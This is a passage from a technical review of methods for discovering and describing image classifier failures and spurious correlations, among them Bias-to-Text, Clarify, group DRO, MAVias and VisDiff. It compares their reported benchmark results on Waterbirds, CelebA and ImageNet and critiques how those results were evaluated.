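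Most of the missing words have a near-synonym that is still listed, so a developer would probably reach the same general conclusion with any of the five captioning models. The exact keywords are less dependable, and they differ even between the paper's own lists. The appendix list for waterbirds doesn't include "bamboo", and its top landbird keyword is "ocean", which ClipCap supposedly missed. The lists probably come from different set-ups.

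Kim and colleagues then scored eight keywords with three alternatives to CLIP. These were OpenCLIP, which has the same design as CLIP but different training data, and BLIP and BLIP-2, which have different designs.

| Class | Keyword | CLIP | BLIP | BLIP-2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.06 | 1.19 | 4.04 | 2.23 |
| Blond | player | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.30 |
| Blond | face | −0.28 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
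| Blond | actress | −1.63 | −1.68 | −4.25 | −2.48 |
| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | 5.22 | 9.85 | 4.68 |
| Waterbird | woods | 2.24 | 3.47 | 7.08 | 4.43 |
| Waterbird | bird | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Waterbird | pond | −0.27 | −0.92 | −1.69 | −0.63 |

Within each class, all four models rank the keywords in the same order. But the scores vary a lot in size between models, so a cut-off chosen for one model doesn't work for another. With a cut-off of 1, CLIP would keep only "man" for blond hair, while BLIP-2 would also keep "player" and "face". "Face" is a false positive, because CelebA consists of portraits.

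### ViG-Bias: captioning only what the classifier used

A caption may describe parts of an image that have nothing to do with the classifier's mistake. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with heatmaps. Its default heatmap method, Grad-CAM, uses the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer to estimate which regions of an image contributed most to a prediction. ViG-Bias hides the regions that score below a chosen threshold before captioning the image, and otherwise follows Bias-to-Text.

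The method assumes that a biased classifier's heatmap highlights the misleading feature. Marani and colleagues tested this on CelebA by outlining the hair and the face in each image. For images that went against the correlation between sex and hair colour, the heatmaps overlapped more with the face than with the hair.

They measured the benefit with Precision@10. This takes the ten images that fit a discovered group best and gives the share that belong to the group researchers already know to be a problem. ViG-Bias raised Bias-to-Text's result from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. The improvement is consistent but small, at about half an image in every ten. The keywords improved more by another measure. When Marani and colleagues added them to the prompts of a CLIP classifier, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.1%, compared with 55.0% for the original Bias-to-Text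 keywords. (Kim and colleagues also used their keywords to retrain classifiers, which is a separate question from whether the keywords are accurate.)

Heatmaps only help with features confined to part of an image. Marani and colleagues note that ViG-Bias would miss a failure caused by image noise or by a difference between cameras, because those affect the whole image.

### Looking for biases without failed images

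Bias-to-Text can find a failure only if the validation set contains images that expose it. If every waterbird in the set is on water, a classifier that relies on the water will look accurate, and captions of its errors won't reveal that reliance. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) makes this objection to error-based methods in general, and several tools from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid the problem.

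Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, extract keywords from the whole training set instead of from the errors. For each class, they keep the keywords that make the class more likely and choose the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the keyword is present reduces uncertainty about the class:

$$\text{MI}(\text{class};\text{keyword})=H(\text{class})-H(\text{class}\mid\text{keyword}),$$

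where $H$ is entropy. They compared this with Bias-to-Text on a set of face photographs in which most young people are women and most old people are men. When 5% of the images went against this pattern, Bias-to-Text's top keywords were "man" for young faces and "woman" for old ones, which correctly describe the exceptions. With no exceptions in the training set, its top keywords were "glasses" and "jugglings". The new method gave "woman" and "man" in both cases.

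This stability is also a limitation, because the mutual information depends only on the training data. It would be the same for every classifier trained on those images, including one that had learned to ignore a person's sex. It therefore describes what a classifier might have learned, and a developer still has to test whether the classifier fails. The same is true of ConceptScope, which uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks an image's representation into separate features) to find features that are unusually common in a class. In ImageNet, about 75% of leatherback turtle photographs show a beach. ConceptScope reports that captions were a poor way to detect such features because they were often too general, with "pattern" in place of "dotted pattern". Detection from LLaVA-NeXT's captions had an average F1 score of 0.58 across six datasets, compared with 0.72 for ConceptScope.

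Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, examine the classifier itself without needing its errors. Their method works on a simple classifier that separates CLIP's image vectors with a flat boundary. Because CLIP places texts in the same space, they can compare the vector for "bird" with the vector for "forest, bird" and see whether adding "forest" moves it toward one class:

$$\cos\alpha=\vec n\cdot\frac{f_{\text{text}}(\text{forest, bird})-f_{\text{text}}(\text{bird})}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(\text{forest, bird})-f_{\text{text}}(\text{bird})\rVert},$$

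where $\vec n$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary. They repeat this for about 160,000 concepts and filter out those that describe the class itself.

Both tools were tested on more than 4,000 versions of CelebA and 12 of Waterbirds, each with a bias of known strength. On CelebA, CUBIC's first answer was right 21% of the time and Bias-to-Text's 4%. On Waterbirds, Bias-to-Text scored 33% and CUBIC 29%, but with 12 datasets and two classes, that is a difference of one answer out of 24. The comparison also puts Bias-to-Text at a disadvantage, since the test images have the same bias as the training images and the most extreme versions contain no images that go against the bias. CUBIC is designed for that situation, but it can audit only this one type of classifier.

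*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written description of the classifier's task and needs no labelled images. This would suit someone who has downloaded a classifier and has no test data for it.

### Sentences instead of keywords

Other new tools still look for failures but describe them in more detail. The hypotheses in *GH-ESD* can describe a relation between two things, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", while a keyword can name an object or a place but not a relation. The tool keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as image regions fit it better. Its Precision@10 is 100% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, where Bias-to-Text scores 92% and 64%, respectively. ConceptScope also scores 100% on both, so these datasets are now too easy to show which of the newer tools is better.

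On object detection, a harder test, GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions. Of these, 74% were relevant to a failure that experts had identified, and they covered 90% of those failures. HiBug2, which combines separate tags as a person might combine keywords, produced 3,666 descriptions, of which 36% were relevant, and they covered 71% of the failures. GH-ESD's sentences therefore gave a developer far less to read and missed fewer failures, although the LLM that judged relevance, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

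## Retraining a classifier from a written description of its failures: Clarify

A developer who knows that a classifier fails on waterbirds in forests can find such pictures in the training set and give them more weight when retraining. Bias-to-Text does this with generated keywords, and Clarify does it with phrases that people write.

### From a phrase to a training signal

Retraining of this kind needs a group label for every training image. Kim and colleagues get the labels by having CLIP match each image to prompts built from the high-scoring keywords, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". The matches divide CelebA images into men and everyone else, and Waterbirds images into land and water backgrounds. For Waterbirds, the researchers sorted the keywords into land and water themselves. Each dataset has two classes, so combining the classes with these categories gives four groups per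 dataset.

The simplest way to use the labels is reweighting, which gives images from rare groups a larger weight so that every group counts equally. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), the method Sagawa and colleagues studied on Waterbirds, concentrates instead on whichever group is doing worst. Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when predictions are wrong or unsure. If $\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and group $g$ has $n_g$ images, group DRO looks for

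$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

For example, suppose a training set has 950 waterbirds on water and 50 on land, and training could produce any of three models:

| Model | Loss on water | Loss on land | Average over all images | Average with groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.50 | **0.094** | 0.76 | 1.50 |
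| B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.111 | **0.21** | 0.32 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |

Only 5% of the images are on land, so ordinary training favors model A even though it does badly on them. Reweighting favors B, and group DRO favors C. The group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and uses the weights to update the model.

Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left CelebA at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the network from fitting the training images perfectly. With this penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. After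 further tuning, group DRO also beat reweighting, by 91.4% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.9% to 83.3% on CelebA.

### Retraining on generated keywords

Kim and colleagues ran group DRO with the labels they had inferred from keywords, and compared it with group DRO on the true labels.

| Training method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
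| Ordinary | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Group DRO, labels from keywords | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

The keywords worked as well as the true labels. The keywords' small lead is within the variation between training runs, although Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the true labels could explain it. Worst-group accuracy rose by 43 points on CelebA and 28 on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 2 and 5 points respectively.

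A missing or badly chosen keyword would have made little difference to this success, because "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch" all went into the land group. The researchers also knew that each dataset had one main bias and what its two sides were.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method on MetaShift, a collection of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. With only these two classes, retraining on keywords such as "street" and "room" raised worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 74.5% in the mildest of three settings and from 37.5% to 51.6% in the most biased. With ten classes, the gains were only 1.5 to 2.3 points. Using true group labels there gave similarly small gains of 0.2 to 3.7 points, so poor keywords were not the main obstacle.

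### Clarify: people write the description

In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a person describes the classifier's failure. The interface shows validation images from one class, with correctly classified images on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then measures how similar each image is to the user's phrase, and the interface splits the images at a similarity threshold.

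The user also sees an error score from 0 to 1. For a given threshold, let $a$ be the share of errors that the phrase matches and $b$ the share of correct images that it doesn't match. The score is

$$2\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-0.5\right)=a+b-1$$

at the threshold that makes it highest. A phrase that matches 70% of the errors and 20% of the correct images therefore scores 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. The user can keep trying phrases to improve the score.

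To retrain the classifier, Clarify splits the class's training images at the same threshold and minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, which is group DRO with two groups. It retrains only the last layer, on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder.

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online, all native English speakers with some programming experience but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. The participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

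| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Both classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, average of 26 non-experts | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best non-expert | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Clarify, one of the researchers | 75.7% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 81.3% | 89.2% |

Lee and colleagues summarise the non-experts' results as an average gain of 17.1%, which doesn't match the gain over any single baseline in their results. The gain over ordinary training was 53 points on CelebA but only 6 on Waterbirds, where average accuracy also fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. The results are also optimistic because they use only each person's best phrase. The researchers chose that phrase by worst-group accuracy, which can only be measured with the true group labels that Clarify is supposed to make unnecessary.

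Some participants wrote phrases too general to help, such as "birds". Others noticed failures outside the known bias. On CelebA, they found the classifier often got "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair wrong, which the usual division into men and women would not reveal.

### Thirty-one descriptions for ImageNet

ImageNet has no list of known biases, so it is a harder test. Here the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. They found 31 classes in which the classifier consistently failed on a certain kind of image, such as sliding doors on cars, partridges in tall grass and bakeries seen from the street. After retraining, which used no new images, average accuracy on the difficult images rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

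The researchers measured this gain on the same validation images they had looked at when writing the phrases. They had picked groups with low accuracy on those images, so some of the gain could be a return to normal after an unlucky sample. The failures are probably real, because the unrepaired classifier also did worse on these groups in ImageNet-V2, a separately collected test set.

At least one of these 31 failures is close to an earlier finding, although Lee and colleagues believe that nobody had identified them before. Their phrase for the class "mouse" was "desk and laptop", and Kim and colleagues had already traced the keyword "desk" to photographs with more than one reasonable label.

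### Human phrases against generated keywords

Lee and colleagues then ran Bias-to-Text on the same 31 classes and retrained the classifier with the top keyword for each.

| Source of the description | Accuracy on the difficult group before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers using Clarify | 21.1% | 28.7% |
| Top Bias-to-Text keyword | 45.2% | 44.3% |

The keywords picked out easier images, and retraining on them did not help. The human phrase was never the top keyword and was among the top ten for only 5 of the 31 classes. For bighorn sheep, the researchers wrote "rocky hillside", while the top keyword was "goat", which describes the animal rather than its surroundings. For spotlights, they wrote "shining", while the top keyword was "street lamp", which applied to only one image.

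This is good evidence that a developer should check the top keyword before retraining on it, but weaker evidence that people find failures better than software does, because the comparison favoured the human phrases. The researchers were testing their own system, and they compared the two methods only on classes where they had already found a failure, so a class where only Bias-to-Text had found one would have been left out. They could also revise a phrase until its error score improved, whereas Bias-to-Text had one attempt.

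The human phrases were not independent of generated keywords either. Lee and colleagues used a procedure from Bias-to-Text to reduce 1,000 classes to 100. They captioned the images, extracted up to 50 keywords per class, and kept the classes whose keywords had the highest error scores. The interface then showed the top ten keywords for each class as a starting point. The experiment therefore compared a person aided by keywords with keywords alone. Lee and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend combining human input with generated keywords.

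### Why keywords worked on small datasets and not on ImageNet

One reason is that ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and Bias-to-Text looks for keywords only in the errors. Many keywords in the comparison applied to just one or two images, so their accuracy of 0% meant very little. Kim and colleagues had used ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class. They could do so because they were auditing a CLIP classifier that had not been trained on those images.

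Waterbirds and CelebA also have a single strong bias, so most high-scoring keywords relate to it. On ImageNet, a class can fail for several unrelated reasons, and the top keyword may describe a similar class or a few unusual images. Kim and colleagues had sorted the Waterbirds keywords into sensible groups, but nobody did this for ImageNet before retraining.

Other researchers have found it just as hard to list the biases of a large dataset. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) calls it impractical to identify a representative set of spurious correlations in the data used to train large models. It starts instead from errors on existing tests, and people check whether a spurious correlation explains each error. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2024) looks for pairs of features that often occur together in image captions, such as kites and people.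 Many pairs are harmless, like smiles and visible teeth, so a person selects which correlations to remove. Reweighting then makes the second feature equally common whether or not the first is present.

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) note in *LADDER* that improving a classifier on its worst group can increase errors in other groups, which makes it harder to repair several failures at once. They use GPT-4o to propose several biases from captions, then retrain a separate copy of the classifier's last layer for each bias. For a new image, the method uses the copy whose bias best matches that image.

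### MAVias: removing irrelevant features without looking for failures

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) treats everything irrelevant to the class as a possible bias, so it doesn't have to find the right keyword. An image-tagging model with a 4,585-tag vocabulary lists what is in each training image. GPT-4o then separates the tags that define the class from those that don't. For landbirds, the irrelevant tags include "tree", "branch" and "forest".

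A vision-language model turns each image's irrelevant tags into a vector, and a small extra layer converts the vector into a score for each class. Training adds these scores to the classifier's own:

$$z=z_{\text{main}}+z_{\text{tag}}.$$

Suppose the classifier has no preference yet between "waterbird" and "landbird". If a waterbird is on a lake, the tags might favour the correct class by 3 points. The combined prediction is then 95% "waterbird", which leaves little error for the classifier to learn from. If the waterbird is in a forest and the tags favour "landbird" by 3 points, the combined prediction is only 5% "waterbird". The forest image therefore has about 20 times as much influence on the classifier's scores. Another term in the loss keeps the two sets of scores in proportion, and without it worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% to 89.4%. After training, the developer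 discards the extra layer, so the classifier works from the image alone.

That 93.7% is higher than the 90.7% from Bias-to-Text keywords, although the two papers used different training set-ups. On UrbanCars, an artificial dataset with two biases, accuracy with Clarify fell by 6.7 points when both the background and a nearby object were misleading, compared with 40.1 points for the best earlier method that used no bias labels.

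Sarridis and colleagues also tested MAVias on ImageNet9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. When they replaced the backgrounds with ones from random classes, MAVias scored 89.6% and an ordinary classifier scored 85.1%. On the original pictures, MAVias scored 96.9%, slightly below the ordinary classifier's 97.7%. They attribute the lower score to the loss of helpful shortcuts.

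GPT-4o's mistakes may also have contributed. On three datasets, it recognised only 72% to 79% of the tags the researchers considered relevant to the class, so MAVias could discourage a classifier from using legitimate features. For example, the irrelevant tags for landbirds include "yellow", which may describe the bird itself.

MAVias does not use the classifier's errors, so its tags do not describe its failures. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use even less text. They direct the classifier towards the relevant part of the image with a broader category, such as "bird" for "waterbird", and report better results than strong baselines without labelling any training images by group. Developers who only want a better classifier may therefore not need a description of how the old one failed.

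### What a successful repair proves

If retraining on a phrase improves the worst group, the phrase has probably selected images that the classifier needed to learn more from, but it may still be wrong about what those images have in common. Clarify's user study gives the clearest evidence of this. Only 4 of the 26 participants' most effective phrases for CelebA mentioned men, even though the known problem is blond men. The others included "pink", "smiles", "glasses" and "white backgrounds". Worst-group accuracy averaged 83.7% across the 26 phrases, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so none can have produced less than 68%, which is more than double the 31.1% from ordinary training.

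A likely explanation is that any phrase for the class "blond" makes retraining put more weight on blond people in general. Weighting the two classes equally, without a phrase, already raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%. Some of the remaining gain could come from choosing each participant's best result.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 90.0% with both keywords and 90.4% with "man" alone. They present this as evidence that a bad keyword does no harm. It also means that a developer can't tell from a successful repair which keywords in a list are correct.

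Newer results show how loosely a successful repair is tied to accurate discovery. *GH-ESD* compares four tools, including FACTS, which finds failures by clustering images:

| Tool | Waterbirds, Precision@10 | Waterbirds, worst group after repair | CelebA, Precision@10 | CelebA, worst group after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 86% | 89.6% | 85% | 87.8% |
| Domino | 100% | 89.8% | 90% | 82.7% |
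| FACTS | 100% | 88.9% | 90% | 60.0% |
| GH-ESD | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 88.2% |

On Waterbirds, the results of the four repairs differ by no more than the variation between runs, even though LADDER was less precise at finding the failing images. On CelebA, Domino and FACTS were equally precise, but their repairs differed by 23 points. LADDER used its own repair method, so only the other three are directly comparable.

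GH-ESD also repaired an object detector using the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Giving more weight to matching training images raised the average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100. Ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images reached only 28.6, so the extra images of bicycles cannot explain the whole gain. But the targeted version also used a different training objective. To separate the effect of the description from that of the objective, researchers would need to repeat the repair with an unrelated phrase that selects the same number of images.

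A failed repair is also inconclusive, because a correct description may match too few training images, or the fault may lie in a part of the network that retraining leaves unchanged. Retraining can make the classifier worse if the description matches mislabeled images. For example, giving more weight to the bees that ImageNet labels as flies would teach the classifier to repeat the mistake.

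## Describing how two sets of images differ: VisDiff

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, which applies the propose-then-verify design of D3 and D5 to images. Bias-to-Text and Clarify compare a classifier's errors with its correct answers, but VisDiff accepts any two sets of images, so a developer can also use it to compare two datasets or the outputs of two image generators.

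### From forty captions to a ranked list

VisDiff draws 20 random images from each of the two sets, A and B. BLIP-2, a captioning model, writes a short caption for each image, and GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and proposes ten things that are more common in set A. VisDiff does this three times with new samples, which gives up to 30 proposals. It then scores each proposal on all the images in both sets.

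If $v(x,y)$ measures how well image $x$ fits description $y$, the difference score $s_y$ has the same form as D5's validity: the average of $v(x,y)$ over set A minus its average over set B. VisDiff uses CLIP similarity for $v$ and ranks the proposals by AUC, here the chance that a random image from set A scores above a random one from set B. The two measures are closely related. If $v$ were a yes-or-no answer, and ties counted as half, the AUC would be

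$$\text{AUC}_y=\frac{1+s_y}{2},$$

so a description that fits 70% of set A and 30% of set B would have a difference score of 0.4 and an AUC of 0.7.

VisDiff also runs a t-test on the similarities and drops proposals with a p-value above 0.05. This filter is much weaker than D5's threshold of 0.001, and would let through one or two of 30 false proposals on average. Like D5's test, the t-test includes examples given to the proposer. In a set of 100 images, the proposer's three samples of 20 cover about half.

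### VisDiffBench

To test the method, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. Fourteen pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with cartoons, sculptures or other renditions of the same classes. Another 23 compare ImageNet images with synthetic versions that have a known change, such as being set "at dusk". For the remaining 150, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and the researchers downloaded the top 100 Bing image results for each sentence. Fifty of these pairs are easy (for example, dogs versus cats playing in a park), 50 are medium (SUVs versus sedans) and 50 are hard (people practising yoga versus meditating in the mountains).

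GPT-4 also scores the answers, giving 1 for a match with the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On the hard pairs, VisDiff averaged 0.61 for its first answer and 0.80 for the best of its first five. The paper describes these figures as 61% and 80% of differences identified, but they include half marks for partial matches. An average of 0.61 is possible with as few as 22% full matches if every other answer is a partial match.

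The task is hard for people too. Human annotators who looked at the image sets agreed that 96% of the benchmark's labels were correct, but when they described the differences independently, with up to five attempts, they matched only 76% of the labels.

### Three proposers and three rankers

Dunlap and colleagues compared three ways to propose differences. The first uses captions, as described above. The second arranges the 40 images in a grid and shows it to a vision-language model as a single picture. The third averages the embeddings (the model's internal vectors) of the images in each sample, subtracts one average from the other, and has a language model turn the result into words.

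The paper also compares three rankers: CLIP similarity, a vision-language model asked whether an image contains the described feature, and a language model asked the same question but given a caption instead of the image.

| Proposer | Ranker | Easy pairs, first answer | Hard pairs, first answer | Hard pairs, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | CLIP | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
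| Image grid (GPT-4V) | CLIP | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Image grid (LLaVA-1.5) | CLIP | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Subtracted embeddings (BLIP-2) | CLIP | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about images (LLaVA-1.5) | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Questions about captions (Vicuna-1.5) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Captions omit details. For example, VisDiff missed the difference between buttercream and fondant cupcakes because the captions were too generic. But shrinking 40 images to fit in a grid also loses detail. BLIP-2 captions each image separately, and GPT-4 was good at finding a pattern across short texts. More detailed captions did not help. With LLaVA-1.5's captions, which were almost ten times as long as BLIP-2's, the first-answer score on hard pairs fell to 0.51.

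Captions beat only the weaker models by a large margin, although the paper says they did so against all the other proposers throughout. GPT-4V, given the images in a grid, did better than captions on easy pairs and scored 0.04 lower on the 50 hard pairs, a difference of two correct answers.

A newer test suggests that the grid was the problem. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, repeated the comparison on pictures of road users and traffic objects. For all three proposers they used Qwen3-VL, a recent model that can take in many images without a grid. On pictures from the web, the first answer scored 0.73 with images, 0.70 with captions and 0.33 with subtracted embeddings. On two sets of images from driving datasets, captions scored slightly higher than images on one and about the same on the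 other. Captioning is therefore no longer necessary for this task, though it does little harm.

Subtraction works when one set has something extra. For example, "clipart of a dog" minus "a dog" leaves something like "clipart", but subtracting "dog" from "cat" doesn't give a similarly meaningful result. This proposer scored 0.68 on the ImageNet variants, where most differences are of the first kind.

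CLIP's advantage as a ranker comes largely from its continuous scores. A model that answers only yes or no can't distinguish an image that fits a description well from one that barely fits. CLIP also needs less computation. To rank 30 descriptions on 1,000 images, it processes each description and image once, 1,030 inputs in all, whereas a question-answering model has to answer 30,000 questions. Without a ranker, GPT-4's own ordering scored 0.54 for the first answer on hard pairs and 0.68 for the best of five.

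However, CLIP's training limits what it can rank. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets, and its top-ranked answer scored only 0.02. Captions from a model trained on X-rays raised that to 0.10. With those captions, the full list of proposals usually contained a good answer (the best one scored 0.78), but CLIP rarely ranked it first. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on X-rays raised the score of the top-ranked answer to 0.29. Further changes, including several rounds of proposals and close-ups of relevant regions, raised it to 0.47.

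### GPT-4 as author, proposer and judge

GPT-4 wrote the 150 sentence pairs, proposed VisDiff's answers and marked those answers. This could inflate the scores in two ways. The benchmark favours differences that GPT-4 can generate and express in a short phrase, and Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that it includes none involving position, size or image quality. GPT-4 may also give higher marks to answers worded as it would word them.

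GPT-4's marks on 200 answers had a correlation of 0.80 with the average marks of four people, compared with 0.62 for GPT-3.5. This supports using GPT-4 to judge which answers are better, but correlation doesn't show whether its marks are consistently higher than people's.

When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the proposer and GPT-4 remained the judge, the first answer scored 0.60 on hard pairs, almost the same as with GPT-4 as the proposer. This gives some reassurance that GPT-4 does not favour its own proposals. The gap was larger on easy pairs (0.81 with GPT-3.5 against 0.88 with GPT-4) and medium pairs (0.67 against 0.75), but GPT-4 may have been the better proposer there.

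Truetsch and colleagues wrote the list of differences themselves, used Qwen3-VL to propose answers, and had a different model, gpt-oss-120b, judge them. The first answers scored 0.84, 0.75 and 0.59 on easy, medium and hard web pairs, close to VisDiff's 0.88, 0.75 and 0.61. The models were newer and the pairs different, so this doesn't rule out inflated scores in 2023, but it shows that scores this high are possible without one model filling every role. *VDiff-Bench* (2026), which tests differences between two single images, uses multiple-choice questions and so needs no LLM judge.

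### Mixed sets and rare differences

In VisDiffBench, nearly every image in a set shows the feature that defines the set, but a classifier's errors are rarely so uniform. To imitate messier data, Dunlap and colleagues swapped images between the two sets. When they swapped 30% of the images in the hard pairs, the first-answer score fell only from 0.63 to 0.49. When they swapped half, it fell almost to zero, as it should, because the two sets were then equivalent.

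After a 30% swap, a feature that was in all of set A and none of set B is in 70% of set A and 30% of set B, which is still a large difference. Many failures are much rarer than that. Truetsch and colleagues give the example of nuImages, a driving dataset in which only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances. A random sample of 60 vehicles, the number VisDiff would use, would include an ambulance about once in 300 attempts.

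The ranker has trouble with rare features too. Suppose a feature appears in a share $c$ of set A and never in set B, and the sets are otherwise alike. Even if CLIP recognised the feature perfectly, the AUC would be only

$$c\cdot 1+(1-c)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{1+c}{2}.$$

A feature in 5% of set A therefore has an AUC of at most 0.525, and a vague description that fits slightly more of set A than of set B could easily outrank it. Truetsch and colleagues diluted both sets with images from a third set. Accuracy held up until about half of the images came from the third set, then dropped quickly.

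In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods find rare differences between two sets of photographs that share a subject. For example, both sets might show dogs, with surfboards in some pictures in one set and motorcycles in some pictures in the other. The distinguishing object appeared in roughly 5% to 50% of images. The researchers scored each answer by how close it was in meaning to the right one, where 1 is identical. VisDiff averaged 0.30. Their own method, which measures thousands of visual features in every image and picks those that differ most between the sets, averaged 0.55.

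One version of their method isolates the part of VisDiff's problem that comes from random sampling. It still captions images and has a language model compare the captions, but it uses the ten images from each set that a small classifier ranks as most distinctive. This version scored 0.47. D3 had chosen its example texts in much the same way, but VisDiff left out that step. On VisDiff's own hard pairs, where nearly every image shows the difference, the feature-based method scored only slightly higher than VisDiff (0.55 against 0.52), with VisDiff now using GPT-5-mini as its proposer.

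The verifier is still necessary with stronger models. Truetsch and colleagues also gave Qwen3-VL 100 images from each set and had it propose and rank the differences in one step. When they shuffled the two sets completely, the model still named the original "difference" in 35% of cases. It could probably still see two kinds of image in the mixture, but neither was more common in one set than in the other, so the difference it reported was false.

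### What the audits found, and what other evidence supports

Dunlap and colleagues then used VisDiff where nobody knew the answer. In the best-supported finding, VisDiff reported that version 2 of the image generator Stable Diffusion produces more vibrant colours and more pictures with frames or borders than version 1. VisDiff proposed these differences from images generated with one collection of prompts, and their AUCs were nearly the same on images generated with another (0.72 and 0.70 for "vibrant colors"). The researchers also measured both features without CLIP. Average colour saturation was only slightly higher in version 2, by 2% on the first collection and 5% on the second. An edge detector found long, straight white lines in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's, which is good evidence for the borders.

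Another audit compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later test set whose makers tried to copy the original collection process. Models trained on ImageNet are 11 to 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2, and the reason was unclear. VisDiff's top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". ImageNetV2's images were uploaded to Flickr from 2012 to 2014, and ImageNet's in 2010 or earlier. These dates support a change in period and perhaps in style, but they don't show that the photographs came from Instagram or that the change lowered accuracy.

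The comparison of CLIP with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has the least independent support. Both models classify about three quarters of ImageNet images correctly. Dunlap and colleagues took the 100 classes where CLIP had the largest lead, and compared the images that only CLIP classified correctly with all the others. VisDiff's top descriptions included close-ups of everyday objects, brands and product labels, and people interacting with objects. For tobacco shops, where CLIP's accuracy was 96% and ResNet's 50%, it reported a "sign hanging from the side of a building". Earlier research had found that CLIP responds strongly to text in images, so signs could plausibly explain the gap. But the researchers did not compare the models' accuracy on shops with and without signs. The ranker was also a CLIP model, so it may share blind spots with the CLIP model being audited.

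### When a difference is a failure description

The meaning of a difference depends on which sets of images are compared. For the class "dining table", for example, VisDiff reported that ImageNetV2 has more "people posing for a picture" than ImageNet. This describes the datasets, and it would be true even if every classifier handled people perfectly.

In a separate audit, set A held the ImageNet images that two ResNet models both misclassified, and set B held the images they classified correctly. One of the top two descriptions was "people interacting with objects". Because the sets differ in whether the models succeeded, this can be read as the candidate failure description "misclassifies objects when people are interacting with them."

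The researchers tested a simpler version of the description. They used an object detector to find people, and chose classes with similar numbers of images with and without them. ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.2% with people and 70.0% without, and ResNet-101's was 68.8% and 72.3%. Both models were less accurate on images with people, as the description suggests, but it is very imprecise, because they still classified about two thirds of the matching images correctly. The test also checked only whether a person was present, not whether the person was interacting with anything.

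These figures also limit how much people could explain about ImageNetV2. If the gap is the same in both datasets, the loss of accuracy due to people is

$$\big(\text{share with people in ImageNetV2}-\text{share with people in ImageNet}\big)\times\text{gap}.$$

Even if every ImageNetV2 image contained a person and no ImageNet image did, this difference would lower accuracy by at most 3.6 points, far less than the observed drop of 11 to 14 points.

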